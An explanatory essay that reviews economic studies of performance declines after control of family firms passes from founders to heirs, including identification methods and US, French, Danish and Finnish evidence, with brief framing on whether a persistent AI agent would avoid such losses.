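# Founders and heirs: why performance falls in family firms and political dynasties, and whether an AI agent that persists would avoid the loss

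## What is compared and how the studies identify causes

Control of a family firm often passes from parent to child, and political families pass on offices and constituencies in much the same way. In *What is a Family Firm and Why Does It Matter?*, Bennedsen, Lu and Mehrotra (2025) estimate that families control 54 per cent of listed companies worldwide. Economists have spent decades measuring how family firms perform after control passes to a new leader. Many studies find that a business does worse under the founder's relatives than it did under the founder, or than it would have done under an unrelated manager, while others find no gap.

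Why do heirs often do worse than founders, and would an agent that never hands over control escape the loss? People age and die, so every firm and every dynasty has to change leaders. A persistent AI agent, meaning an AI system that keeps its goals, knowledge and resources over time by continuing to run or by being copied, would not have to. Such an agent could avoid the loss if results fall because control changes hands, but not if they fall because the founder had a run of luck or because the market that made the family rich has matured.

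### Founders, heirs and family firms

A founder is the person who created the firm, or the first member of a family to hold a political office. Company histories are messy, so researchers need a rule for identifying the founder. Villalonga and Amit (2005), in *How do family ownership, control and management affect firm value?*, look for the person responsible for the firm's early growth, and accept a name only if at least two public sources agree on it and none names someone else. Under that rule, the Ochs-Sulzberger family counts as the founder of the New York Times, although it bought the company when it was bankrupt.

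An heir is a successor related to the founder or the departing leader by blood, marriage or adoption. Some families use adoption to recruit successors, as at the Japanese carmaker Suzuki, which long passed control to sons-in-law whom the family had adopted. A professional successor is a new chief executive who is unrelated to the controlling family, whether promoted from within the firm or hired from outside. When listed family firms replace a family chief executive with a professional, nearly 60 per cent promote an existing employee, according to Barroso, Kowalewski and Luitel (2026), writing for the European Corporate Governance Institute. A hand-off is any transfer of control, whoever receives it.

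"Family firm" is the most loosely defined term. Villalonga and Amit start from a broad definition, in which the founder or a relative by blood or marriage is an officer or director, or owns at least 5 per cent of the shares. Bennedsen and colleagues found 149 definitions, of about 28 distinct kinds, in 122 empirical papers. More than eight in ten include ownership, with thresholds from a single share to over half. Fewer than one in ten require the family to have passed the firm on, or even to intend to.

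The choice of definition changes which companies are studied. If a family firm is any company in which one person or family owns more than half the shares, over 95 per cent of Danish limited companies qualify. The share drops to 77 per cent if a family member must also be in top management, to 50 per cent if at least two family members must be involved, and to well below 25 per cent if two generations must be involved.

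### Three comparisons

Studies of succession compare founders with heirs, heirs with professional successors, and family firms with other firms. Summaries of the literature often treat these comparisons as one, though each can give a different result.

The difference in performance between a founder and an heir (the founder–heir gap) measures what the firm loses when the founder goes. It reflects everything that leaves with the founder, including skill, drive, knowledge and standing with customers, as well as anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the firm's age and the state of its market.

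The gap between an heir and a professional successor measures what a firm loses by choosing its leader from within the family. It leaves out the loss of the founder, since both leaders are successors. If a firm earns 15 per cent on its assets under its founder, would earn 12 under a professional successor, and earns 10 under the founder's son, the founder–heir gap is 5 points. The firm would have lost 3 of those points even under the professional, and it lost the other 2 by choosing the son. An owner who wants the 2 points back needs only a wider search for a successor, so the case for an AI agent that persists rests on the other 3.

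Comparing family firms with other firms is the least informative of the three comparisons, because it groups together founders, heirs and managers hired by a family. Villalonga and Amit studied the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue. Under their broad definition, 37 per cent are family firms, and investors value these more highly than the rest. Under their strictest definition, 7 per cent are, and investors value them less. Amit and Villalonga's later review, *Financial Performance of Family Firms* (2014), attributes the reversal to a single factor, whether the group includes firms that founders still control. Microsoft under Bill Gates, for example, was a family firm under many definitions because of his shareholding, though none of his children had any role in it and he never planned for one to succeed him. When a study finds that family firms outperform, the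 result may therefore be due to founders alone.

Even data on actual hand-offs may not compare heirs with founders. Barroso and colleagues collected more than 1,600 appointments of chief executives in listed family firms around the world. In 55 per cent one hired manager replaced another, in 36 per cent a hired manager replaced a family member, and in 9 per cent a family member replaced a hired manager. Direct hand-offs from one relative to another hardly occurred. In such a sample, the leader before the heir is usually a hired manager, so comparing the firm before and after the heir's arrival does not measure the effect of losing a founder.

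### Profit and market value

Most succession studies measure performance by operating return on assets, which is operating profit divided by the firm's assets. A company with assets of $200 million and an operating profit of $28 million has a return of 14 per cent. Dividing by assets makes large and small firms comparable, and operating profit leaves out interest, so a firm does not look worse just because it borrowed. Details vary between studies. Villalonga and Amit, for instance, deduct depreciation before dividing.

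The other common measure is Tobin's Q, the market value of a firm divided by the replacement cost of its assets. At a Q of 2, investors value the firm at twice what it would cost to replace its assets. Researchers seldom know the replacement cost, so they use book value, the value of the assets in the firm's accounts. Villalonga and Amit add the market value of the common shares to the book value of preferred stock and debt, then divide by the book value of total assets.

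Profit measures what managers have done, while Q reflects what investors expect of them, so Q is sensitive to a firm's stage of life. Young firms with room to grow have a high Q whoever runs them, and founders tend to run young firms. Villalonga and Amit raise this concern about their own data, which cover the boom of the late 1990s, and they control for age and sales growth to address it. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Barroso and colleagues find that in the three years after a family member takes over from a hired manager, profitability rises while the firm's valuation falls. Investors may be slow to recognize a competent relative, or they may see risks that don't yet show in the accounts.

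Most family firms have no share price, so studies must rely on their accounts, which can mislead. To save tax, an owner may shift profit from the old company to one the children already own. The old company then appears to decline around the time of the hand-off, though the family has lost nothing.

### Regression to the mean and survivorship

After an extreme result, the next one tends to lie closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it makes almost any successor to an exceptional founder look bad.

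An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A hundred people each start a firm. Over a decade, a leader earns a return of 10 per cent, plus or minus 4 points for skill and plus or minus 4 points for luck. A coin toss decides each sign. About 25 founders have both skill and luck and earn 18 per cent, about 50 have only one and earn 10, and about 25 have neither and earn 2. Only the firms that earn 18 per cent become worth inheriting.

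Now 25 successors take over those firms, and their luck is a new coin toss. If all of them are as skilled as the founders, they average 14 per cent. If they are ordinary managers, half of them skilled and half not, they average 10 per cent. Returns have then dropped by 8 points without any mistake by the successors. Four of those points were luck, which would have run out even if the founders had stayed, and the other 4 were skill that left with them. The example leaves aside whether children inherit part of a founder's ability, so the results are the same whether the successors are the founders' children or outside professionals. The founder–heir gap is therefore 8 points and the heir–professional gap is zero. A founder who never retired would have earned 14 per cent in the second decade, as would a persistent agent with the founder's skill, so persistence would avoid half of the apparent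 loss.

The size of the drop depends on how strict the filter is. If every firm that earned 10 per cent or more reaches a hand-off, the departing founders average 12.7 per cent, only 2.7 points above ordinary managers. Some filter always operates, because only successful founders have anything to pass on. This effect, called survivorship, is severe in studies of large listed companies, where a founder still in charge must have been among the best of a generation of entrepreneurs. Amit and Villalonga point out that survivorship can also work in the other direction. Firms ruined by weak heirs leave the sample, so the heirs who remain are better than heirs in general. If that filter is the stronger one, the studies understate the gap.

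*Inherited Control and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2006) adjusts for luck in firms' past performance. It covers 335 hand-offs at American listed firms with concentrated ownership or family involvement. In the year before the hand-off, these firms earned about 3 points more than the median of their industries, so some decline was likely whoever took over. Pérez-González subtracted the industry median for the year, then sorted all firms into ten groups by past performance and also subtracted the median of the matching group. After both steps, the starting advantage was close to zero, both for firms about to appoint a relative and for the others.

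Matching firms on past results can bring back regression to the mean, as *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* warns. Suppose firms that choose heirs normally earn 10 per cent, and firms that choose professionals normally earn 14. A researcher who pairs one of each because both earned 12 last year has matched a firm that had a good year with one that had a bad year. A year later both are back at their usual levels, and the heir seems to have lowered returns by 4 points. In Pérez-González's sample the two groups had almost the same average return before the hand-off, 14.1 and 13.9 per cent, which reduces the risk, though one year's averages cannot rule it out.

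### How researchers separate cause from choice

Families do not pick successors at random. One family appoints a daughter because she is gifted, and another hires an outsider because the firm is in trouble. Comparing the two firms mixes the effect of the successor with the reasons for the choice, a problem economists call selection bias. Adjusting statistically for size, age or industry does not reliably remove this bias. *Labour by Design* (Hull, Kolesár and Walters, 2022) recounts a 1986 test by the economist LaLonde, who took a job programme that had assigned its places by lottery and replaced the lottery's losers with comparison groups from ordinary surveys. The standard methods gave widely varying estimates and failed to recover the experimental result. Firms do not choose chief executives by lottery, so succession researchers look for situations that come close to random assignment.

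Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. Suppose returns fall from 14 to 10 per cent in firms that hand over to heirs, and from 13 to 11 per cent in firms that hand over to professionals. The estimated loss from choosing an heir is the difference between the two falls, 2 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effects of a firm's permanent traits, such as a famous brand, and of events that affect both groups equally, such as a recession. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that if the first group had also chosen professionals, its returns would have changed by the same amount as the second group's. Nobody can observe this, so researchers check whether the groups' returns moved together before the hand-off. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020), a guide to the method, treats this check as a minimal requirement that doesn't guarantee the assumption holds.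 *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) shows that the assumption also depends on how the choice was made. A family that installs a son because it foresees easy years violates the assumption, even if the earlier trends match.

An instrumental variable is a chance influence on who succeeds that affects performance in no other way. In a study of Danish firms, Morten Bennedsen and three co-authors use the sex of the departing leader's first-born child. In a made-up example, 40 per cent of the firms where chance favours an heir appoint one, against 30 per cent of the rest, and the favoured firms earn half a point less on average. Chance has changed the successor in one firm out of ten, so the whole half-point must come from those firms. Dividing 0.5 by 0.10 gives a loss of 5 points per heir. This estimate applies only to families whose choice chance could change,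 not to those who would have chosen a relative, or a professional, in any case. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) describes the condition that the chance influence affects performance in no other way as the method's most critical and usually most controversial assumption. If the chance influence also changes how hard the old leader works in his last years, part of the half-point has nothing to do with the successor, and the division multiplies that error by ten.

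Regression discontinuity suits cases where each unit has a score and a cutoff in that score determines who receives the treatment (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019, *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*). In an election between two candidates, the score is the vote share and the cutoff is 50 per cent. A candidate with 50.2 per cent takes office and one with 49.8 per cent does not, though rain on polling day could have reversed the result. Narrow winners and losers are therefore much alike, so later differences between them, such as whether a relative wins a seat, reflect the office itself more than the family's earlier wealth or popularity. The design is used mainly to study politicians, because boards do not appoint chief executives by score. Its estimate applies at the cutoff and may not hold for safe seats.

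## Firms run by founders against firms run by their descendants

The simplest way to see whether succession hurts performance is to compare companies by who runs them. Among large American companies, those still run by their founders have higher market values and better share returns than the rest, which economists call the founder premium. Companies run by founders' descendants have no such lead, and in some samples investors value them below companies that no family controls.

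### Founders and descendants in large American firms

Anderson and Reeb (2003), in *Founding-Family Ownership and Firm Performance*, studied the S&P 500, an index of large listed American companies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Advantages of Family Ownership* puts their sample at 403 firms, excluding banks and utilities, from 1992 to 1999. Founding families were present in a third of the index, and their firms outperformed the others, though Anderson and Reeb had expected the families to hold their companies back. Firms also did better under a chief executive from the family than under an outsider, but this result does not separate founders from their children.

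Villalonga and Amit separated founder-run from descendant-run firms in data on 508 Fortune 500 firms from 1994 to 2000, a total of 2,808 firm-years (one firm observed for one year). Using Anderson and Reeb's definition of a family firm, they first found an average Tobin's Q of 2.17 for family firms and 1.95 for the others. They then sorted the family firms by who held the posts of chief executive and chairman of the board.

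| Who runs the firm | Average Tobin's Q | Firm-years |
|---|---|---|
| Founder is chief executive | 3.12 | 215 |
| Founder is chairman, chief executive is hired | 2.81 | 73 |
| Descendant is chief executive | 1.74 | 316 |
| Descendant is chairman, chief executive is hired | 1.81 | 78 |
| Family firm with both posts held by hired managers | 1.94 | 359 |
| Non-family firm | 1.95 | 1,767 |

In these figures, the gap between founders and heirs is 1.38. Hired chief executives in family firms where the founder has left both posts average about 1.92, only 0.18 above the descendants. If the averages reflected only the leader, a family that chose a professional successor would recover roughly an eighth of that gap. But the averages also reflect the youth of founder-run firms.

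Founders seem to add almost as much value as chairman as they do as chief executive. The difference between 3.12 and 2.81 could be due to chance. Villalonga and Amit suggest that founders may be visionaries or gifted scientists who need not also be good managers. If they are right, a firm loses little when its founder gives up daily management but stays on the board, and loses more when the founder leaves. The evidence for this is thin, covering only 73 firm-years.

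The discount for descendants appears only in the second generation. Firms whose chief executive is the founder's child, or another relative of that generation, have a Q 0.38 below that of non-family firms. Q is 0.02 higher than in non-family firms for the third generation and 0.12 higher for later generations, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. If every hand-off within a family lowered the firm's value, the discount should grow with each generation. Survivorship may be one reason it does not, if only the families that got through the second generation well still have a firm in the Fortune 500. These data cannot distinguish survivorship from a real recovery.

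The size of the premium also depends on how firmly the founder controls the firm. Half of the family firms in the sample used a device, such as a class of shares with extra votes, to give the family voting power beyond its shareholding. Founder-run firms had an average Q of 3.42 without such devices and 2.44 with them, although the difference is only weakly significant. Villalonga and Amit interpret the lower figure as a discount that outside shareholders apply because they cannot outvote the founder. Among firms run by descendants, the devices made no difference (1.75 with them, 1.72 without), so the family's extra voting power cannot explain why these firms do worse.

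### Share returns and investment

A high market value shows what investors think of a founder, but not whether they are right. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, worked out what an investor who bought founder-led firms would have earned. Of the 2,327 large American listed companies in his sample for 1992 to 2002, 361 had a founder or co-founder as chief executive at some point. An investor who held equal amounts of every founder-led firm from 1993 to 2002 would have earned 8.3 per cent a year more than a standard model predicts for shares with the same exposure to four common sources of return. Weighting the holdings by market value raises the figure to 10.7 per cent. Adjusting for the firm's industry, age and other traits, and for the chief executive's tenure and shareholding, lowers the extra return to 4.4 per cent a year. Over ten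 years, that would still leave the investor with roughly half as much money again as they would have had without it.

Fahlenbrach points out that these returns are odd. If investors in 1993 had known what founders were worth, share prices would already have reflected it, and later returns would have been ordinary. He checked whether founder-led firms had reported unexpectedly good profits, or whether investors had at first feared that founders would enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, and found little that could account for returns of this size. The decade may matter, because the adjustment for industry may not remove everything unusual about technology firms in the 1990s. Founder-led firms made up over a fifth of the observations in computers and over a quarter in electronic equipment, compared with about a tenth overall. Fahlenbrach also cites an earlier study by Jayaraman and colleagues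 of 47 founder-led firms between 1980 and 1991, which found no overall effect on share returns.

Founders also put up to 22 per cent more into research and development than other chief executives did, and up to 38 per cent more into buildings and equipment, and they bought companies closer to their own line of business. Heavy spending could be a sign that nobody can restrain the founder, so Fahlenbrach looked at how share prices moved when founder-led firms announced acquisitions. He found no sign that investors disapproved. He suggests that founders often regard the firm as their life's achievement and face less risk of dismissal, so they can wait for results.

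His comparison group includes second-generation family chief executives as well as hired managers, so the 4.4 per cent measures the lead of founders over all successors. It does not show how much of that lead a firm would lose under an heir.

### Founders who choose when to leave

Whether a founder stays depends partly on how the firm is doing, which can distort the premium in either direction. The founders still in office will look better than founders in general if boards remove those who fail, and worse if founders stay through bad years because nobody can remove them.

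Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Understanding the Relationship between Founder-CEOs and Firm Performance*, used instrumental variables because a firm's performance can affect whether its founder remains chief executive. They studied 321 Fortune 500 firms from 1992 to 1999, 50 of which had a founder as chief executive at some point. In a plain comparison, founder-led firms had the usual premium in both Tobin's Q and net income divided by assets, and it remained after they controlled for the chief executive's shareholding, tenure and pay. Their instruments were the proportion of the firm's founders who had died and the number of people who had founded it. A dead founder cannot be chief executive however well the firm is doing, and a firm with more founders has more candidates for the post. Using only the variation in leadership predicted by these instruments, they found that founders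 raise performance, and by more than in the plain comparison.

The plain comparison underestimated the benefit of having a founder in charge because of when founders leave. Once Adams and colleagues removed the founder's contribution to performance, better-performing firms were less likely to have a founder in charge. Founders stepped down more often after very good results and after very bad ones, but departures after good results drove the overall pattern. Adams and colleagues offer two reasons. A founder who wants a child to take over can arrange it more easily when the firm is thriving, and some founders prefer to leave a company in good shape. They also cite Noam Wasserman's study of 202 small internet firms, in which founders were more likely to give up the top job after reaching a milestone such as finishing the product.

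Founders' habit of leaving at a high point biases the two kinds of research on hand-offs in opposite directions. Comparisons across firms count strong companies that founders have just left towards the successors, which makes the founder premium look too small. Comparisons of one firm before and after the hand-off start from an unusually good year, so regression to the mean makes the decline look too large.

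The method assumes that a founder's death affects the firm only by removing the founder as chief executive. The Fortune 500 averages give a reason to doubt this, because firms whose founder stays on as chairman under a hired chief executive have a Q nearly as high as firms run by their founders. A living founder can help from the boardroom or as a large shareholder, and the method would count all of that help as an effect of having the founder as chief executive. The estimate is probably closer to the value of having the founder involved in any role. Firms whose founders have died are also mostly old, which could distort the estimate, though Adams and colleagues control for age. Fahlenbrach used a cruder version of the same idea in his estimates of value and investment, treating all firms incorporated before 1940 as having no living founder.

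Villalonga and Amit used a different correction. They first estimated which firms end up in each group from past Q and firm-specific swings in the share price, which should worry a family with all its wealth in one company more than they worry other investors. They then adjusted Q for the unobserved factors implied by that estimate. As in the work of Adams and colleagues, founders turned out to remain at firms that would otherwise be worth less, and the founder premium grew. The discount for descendants also grew, to a size that is hard to believe. In firms where the family had extra votes, the estimated loss in Q from a descendant was 3.09. Those firms had an average Q of 1.75, which implies a Q of 4.84 without the family, far above the average for firms run by founders. Estimates like these depend heavily on the assumptions behind the correction and add little to the plain averages.

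### Heirs on the French stock market

David Sraer and David Thesmar (2007), in *Performance and Behavior of Family Firms*, found better results for heirs among companies listed on the French stock market between 1994 and 2000. Family firms outperformed companies with no controlling shareholder, even when the founder's descendants ran them, and descendant-run firms did at least as well as firms run by professional managers. Adams and colleagues, however, cite Canadian work in which Randall Morck and his co-authors found that firms controlled by heirs performed worse than others.

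Sraer and Thesmar trace the French result to the way heirs treat their workers. Firms run by descendants paid lower wages than other firms, even for employees of similar age and skill, but protected jobs better when their industry went into a slump. Workers seem to have accepted less pay in return for more security. They would do so only if they believed that whoever promised the security would still be there to provide it, and a family that has run the firm for two generations is easier to believe than a manager who may leave in four years. On this account, the heirs' advantage comes from the family's credibility, which lasts when control passes from parent to child, and has little to do with talent. A persistent AI agent could in principle keep that credibility as well.

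They caution that families may pass on only their best firms. If a family sells its company in a dying trade and gives a daughter the one with a strong brand, she will show better results than the average manager whatever her ability. American data hint at selection in both directions. In Villalonga and Amit's sample, descendants were more likely to run firms that investors had already valued poorly, at least where the family had extra votes. Some relatives take over because a hired manager has failed, as William Clay Ford Jr. did at Ford and James Houghton at Corning. Yet Villalonga and Amit's correction for unobserved factors implied that descendants tend to receive firms that would otherwise be worth more, which agrees with the French caveat. Heirs can therefore look better or worse than they are, depending on whether families in that country mainly give them successful firms or bring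 them in to rescue failing ones.

### Whether the hand-off causes the gap

All four American studies use data from 1992 to 2002, a period that includes a stock-market boom, so they don't show whether the founder premium has lasted. Later research has not settled the wider debate over family control. *Crisis Reveals Character* (Ahrens, 2025) still describes the early research on family firms as divided and the effect of founding families on firms in crisis as largely unknown.

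Even in the 1990s, the premium came from comparing different firms. Among firms where the family has no extra votes, controlling for age, growth, industry and other traits reduces it from 1.45 to 1.09. These controls cannot adjust for what the accounts do not record, such as a product that would have made any leader look good.

Villalonga and Amit compared each firm only with itself in other years, to remove the effect of such traits. The founder premium in firms without extra votes fell again, to 0.56, and the discount for descendants disappeared. But the sample contained only 21 changes between family and non-family status, too few to show whether the discount was real.

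To find out whether the hand-off itself lowers performance, researchers have to observe firms as control passes. They can study hand-offs that happen at a random time, such as after a founder's sudden death, or compare the same firm under the old leader and the new one, as Pérez-González did.

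## What happens to profits when a relative takes over instead of a hired manager

In simple comparisons of successions in the United States and Denmark, operating return on assets does one to two percentage points worse after a relative takes over than after a hired manager does. A Danish estimate from a method closer to an experiment is several times larger. But Finnish research from 2025 finds no consistent loss when the successor is the departing leader's child.

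### Heirs at American listed companies

The 335 hand-offs Pérez-González studied took place between 1980 and 2001. He chose companies founded before 1971 because older companies are more likely to change leaders for ordinary reasons such as retirement. In 122 cases the new chief executive was related by blood or marriage to the departing one, to a founder or to a large shareholder, and in the other 213 the successor was a professional. The heirs took over at 43 on average, eight years younger than the professionals, and their companies had average assets of $1.1 billion.

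He compared each firm's average return in the three years after the handover with its average in the three years before. He left out the year of the change because a new leader may record old losses in it. Returns fell by 1.9 percentage points under heirs and rose by 0.2 under professionals, a gap of 2.1 points, or 15 per cent of the firms' earlier returns. The ratio of market value to book value, which he used to approximate Tobin's Q, rose by 0.25 relative to similar companies under professionals and by only 0.01 under heirs, a gap equal to 16 per cent of the starting value. When he controlled for size, ownership and past performance, the gap was 2.7 points in returns and 0.25 in market-to-book.

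Profits relative to similar companies were already falling before the hand-off, by 1.7 points at firms where an heir was about to take over and by 0.9 points at firms where a professional was. That difference could be due to chance, so the check for parallel trends showed no clear problem.

Share prices are weaker evidence. They rose by about 1.7 per cent in the days around the announcement of a professional successor and did not change when the successor was an heir. Most of the difference comes from a few outside hires, for whom the price rose by 4.8 per cent on average. Over the next three years, shares in the firms with professional successors returned 18 to 29 per cent more than standard models predict. Shares in the heirs' firms returned roughly 9 to 15 per cent more, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Investors often know years in advance who the next leader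 will be, so the price may already reflect the choice by the day of the announcement.

### Which heirs account for the fall

Pérez-González then sorted the new chief executives by undergraduate college, using a 1980 guide that rated 189 American colleges as "very competitive" or better. The standard was modest, since these colleges mainly considered applicants from the top half of their school class. Of the 122 heirs, 68 had attended one of these colleges, and returns at their firms did not change. The firms of the other 54 account for all of the average fall. Their returns fell by 4.3 points, more than a quarter of the earlier level, and 40 of the 54 firms had lower returns.

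Two-thirds of the professional successors had not attended a selective college either, and their firms' profits held up. The gap between heirs and professionals without a selective college was 4.9 points. Pérez-González argues that a hired manager reaches the top job only after decades of work that employers could observe, so by then the college adds no information. A family can promote a relative without such a record, and the college may be one of the few outside signs of the heir's ability or drive.

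The split between heirs from more and less selective colleges rests on small groups. Heirs from the 33 most selective colleges did no better than heirs from the 104 colleges in the third tier, so a selective college seems to separate adequate heirs from weak ones without ranking the adequate ones. Families also tended to appoint heirs from less selective colleges at unusually profitable firms, where some decline was likely under any leader. When these firms are compared with others that had similar past profits, their fall shrinks from 4.3 points to 2.6, so about two-fifths of it was regression to the mean or a general trend. The remaining fall is still large, and Pérez-González could not tell whether these heirs lacked ability or effort.

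The firms' accounts give some idea of why profits fell. At firms led by heirs from less selective colleges, production costs rose by 3 points relative to sales and annual sales growth fell by 7 points, compared with other heirs' firms. Pérez-González also found that professional successors did not cut jobs or sell assets any faster than heirs, so the protection of workers that Sraer and Thesmar found in France does not explain the American gap. Heirs did not increase research spending by more than professionals either, which they might have done if they were giving up profit now for growth later.

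Third- or later-generation heirs did 2.2 points worse than second-generation heirs, but with about 40 such cases the evidence is borderline. Among Fortune 500 firms, by contrast, there was a discount only in the second generation. Survivorship may explain the difference, because Pérez-González followed firms through the hand-off.

### Danish firms and the sex of the first-born child

The families Pérez-González studied chose their own successors. Danish records offered a way around this problem. Denmark's civil register links every resident to parents, children and spouses, and every limited company must report who manages it. In *Inside the Family Firm*, Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006) combined these records and found 5,334 hand-offs between 1994 and 2002, a third of them to a relative. Most of the companies were private and small. Those that passed to a relative had assets of about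 $1.4 million, compared with $8 million for those that hired a professional.

Bennedsen and colleagues began with the same simple comparison as Pérez-González. The table gives the results in percentage points of operating return on assets. "Similar firms" are firms in the same industry with similar past profits. Small mismatches in the last digit are due to rounding.

| Comparison | Change under an heir | Change under a professional | Gap |
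|---|---|---|---|
| United States, unadjusted | −1.88 | +0.21 | 2.09 |
| United States, relative to similar firms | −0.59 | +1.46 | 2.05 |
| Denmark, unadjusted | −1.20 | +0.35 | 1.54 |
| Denmark, relative to similar firms | +0.09 | +1.07 | 0.98 |

Relative to similar firms, the performance of heirs' companies in both countries stayed roughly the same, and most or all of the gap comes from gains under professionals. So although the unadjusted figures suggest that heirs damage their firms, on average firms that appoint heirs seem to miss an improvement they could have had. An AI agent that never hands over control would never appoint a weak heir, but it would also miss any improvement that a new manager brings.

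The simple comparison is not conclusive, because Danish families did not choose successors at random either. Before the hand-off, firms that later appointed a relative were earning 7.4 per cent on their assets, compared with 6.1 per cent for the others. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore used the sex of the departing leader's first-born child as a source of chance variation in the choice of successor. Most of these leaders had their first child before 1980, when few parents could learn the sex of a baby before birth.

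The calculation uses the 4,692 hand-offs in which the departing leader had at least one child. A relative took over in 39.0 per cent of cases where the eldest child was a son and 29.4 per cent where the eldest was a daughter. The 9.6-point difference comes entirely from the leader's children, who took over in 23.5 per cent of cases when the eldest was a son and 12.7 per cent when the eldest was a daughter. The share going to spouses, siblings and other relatives hardly changed. The two groups of firms were alike in size, age and profitability at the hand-off, and in how many children and divorces their departing leaders had.

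Some selection bias may remain. Sons make up 52.8 per cent of the first-borns in the sample, against roughly 51 per cent of all births. That is about the largest difference one would expect from chance alone, but it could also arise because some owners whose eldest child was a daughter sold or closed the firm instead of handing it over.

### How large the loss is

Bennedsen and colleagues say in their abstract that the loss from appointing a relative is "at least four percentage points." When the departing leader's first-born child is a son rather than a daughter, a relative takes over instead of a hired manager in 9.6 more of every 100 firms. If each of those 9.6 firms loses 4 points, firms whose departing leader had a first-born son should do about 0.4 points worse on average (9.6% of 4) than firms whose departing leader had a first-born daughter.

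The actual difference was about three times that. The change in returns was 1.2 points lower in the first-born-son firms than in the others, or 0.8 to 0.9 points lower after controls for size, age and past profits. Dividing 1.2 by 0.096 gives a loss of about 12.5 points per heir, and Bennedsen and colleagues report 12.6 from unrounded figures. With controls, the loss is about 9 points. In their main discussion of results, they describe the loss as at least six points. A separate check that uses deaths gives 3.7 points, the only estimate close to the four in the abstract.

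The estimated loss also changed between drafts. In an earlier version by Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2005), the estimate was at least six percentage points. That version covered 9,511 hand-offs, and a first-born son raised the share of family successions by 7.1 points, compared with 9.6 in the later version.

A drop of 9 percentage points seems too large to be the typical effect of an heir. The firms in the calculation earned an average of 6.7 per cent on their assets, so a drop that size would leave the average firm with an operating loss. With controls, the data are consistent with any drop between about 1 and 16 points, and the low end of that range is close to the gap of 0.8 to 1.4 points in the simple comparison. The Danish evidence that firms earn less under heirs than under professionals is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much less.

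Bennedsen and colleagues suggest that the simple comparison might understate the loss because families may install a relative when they expect good years, and hired managers may inherit harder problems. Alternatively, the sex of the eldest child may affect profits through some route other than the choice of successor. If this lowered returns by only 0.3 points, it would add about 3 points to the estimated loss.

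As a check, they repeated the calculation for changes in profit around a date three years before the hand-off, when the successor could not yet have made a difference. They found no significant effect, but the margin of error was about 8 points either way, so the check would have missed a fairly large distortion. The same calculation for the period after the hand-off gave no sign that the heirs' firms recovered.

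### The families whose choice turned on a son

Out of every 100 departing leaders in the Danish sample, about 29 would have handed over to a relative whether their eldest was a boy or a girl. About 61 would have been followed by a professional in either case. The remaining 10 or so were succeeded by a relative if the eldest was a son and by a professional if it was a daughter. The estimated loss of 9 points applies only to those 10. (The count assumes that no family would do the opposite, appointing a relative because the eldest was a daughter.)

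The restriction matters because the 10 families whose choice depends on having a first-born son may differ from the 29 that appoint a relative regardless. One of the 29 may have an exceptionally able daughter, or a nephew who has run the factory for years. In the 10, the son may owe the job to his sex and birth order. If so, the loss in those families would be larger than under a typical heir.

Bennedsen and colleagues tested this by comparing the qualifications of heirs and professionals. Among all new leaders in the sample, 28 per cent of the heirs had attended college, against 45 per cent of the professionals, a gap of 17 points. In firms whose choice depended on the eldest child's sex, the estimated gap was 31 points. The gap in previous experience as a chief executive was 24 points in these firms, against 13 overall, and the gap in schooling was two years, against one. Only experience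 on other companies' boards did not follow this pattern. Because the estimates for these firms are imprecise, Bennedsen and colleagues concluded that the heirs there do not differ significantly from heirs overall. But three of the four gaps are roughly twice as large in these firms, so the data do not show that the two groups are alike. The loss of 9 points therefore probably overstates the damage done by the average Danish heir.

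### Deaths, boards and fast-growing industries

Families also choose when to hand over a firm. A father may wait until his son is ready, or retire early to make room for him. People rarely choose when they die, so Bennedsen and colleagues repeated the calculation using the death of the departing leader in the year of the hand-off as the chance influence. They estimated a loss of 3.7 points, with much less uncertainty than the first-born method. But a death can also hurt a firm directly, for example if customers dealt only with the person who died. The researchers therefore used the sex of the first-born child again, this time only for firms whose leader had died, and estimated a loss of 15 points. That estimate came from just 447 hand-offs, and the true loss could easily be zero.

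Owners of small firms can also hide profits from the tax authorities, and a family might do so more readily than a hired manager. But the profit gap was no smaller among larger firms and firms with a formal board, where hiding profits should be harder. In the less profitable half of the sample, heirs' firms were also an estimated 17 percentage points more likely to enter bankruptcy or liquidation within three years, though this is only weakly significant. Under-reporting profits would not by itself cause more bankruptcies. The profit gap was about the same in firms where a member of the departing leader's family stayed on the board, so it does not arise only because better-run companies bought some of the firms with hired managers.

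The losses were largest in industries where managing is likely to be hardest. The estimate was 12 points in fast-growing industries, 14 in industries with high wages and 16 in those with well-educated workers, compared with 9 in the whole sample. In industries where relatives often take over, it was 5 points, which could be due to chance. This pattern would be expected if professionals bring skills that matter more in some businesses than in others. But each figure has a margin of error of 8 to 13 points, so the differences between industries are uncertain. Pérez-González found a similar tendency in the United States. Among leaders who had not attended a selective college, the gap between heirs and professionals was wider at firms that spent on research, but the difference was not statistically significant.

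### Finnish children who match the professionals

The strongest reason to narrow the claim comes from Finland, where registers also connect companies to families. *Planning for Family Succession* (Domnisoru and Miller, 2025) covers chief executive departures between 1994 and 2019. Domnisoru and Miller had shareholder records from 2006, so they could tell which firms a family owned, which Bennedsen and colleagues could not. They count a firm as family-owned if the leader's family holds at least half the shares, and in these firms a relative replaced 56 per cent of departing leaders.

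Domnisoru and Miller compared relatives with professionals using difference-in-differences and instrumental variables. They found no systematic underperformance when the departing leader's child took over, whether or not the family owned the firm. Firms did systematically worse when another relative, such as a spouse, sibling, parent or child-in-law, took over. Among businesses too small to have a board or a chief executive, those that passed to a relative grew more in turnover, assets and staff.

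Children and other relatives usually take over in different circumstances. Leaders who handed over to a son or daughter left at about 62 or 63 on average, mostly through retirement or death. Those who handed over to another relative left at 45 or 46. Domnisoru and Miller suggest that children's successions are more often planned. When a wife takes over because her husband leaves mid-career, the firm may already be in trouble, and the poor results that follow may then have more to do with why he left than with her.

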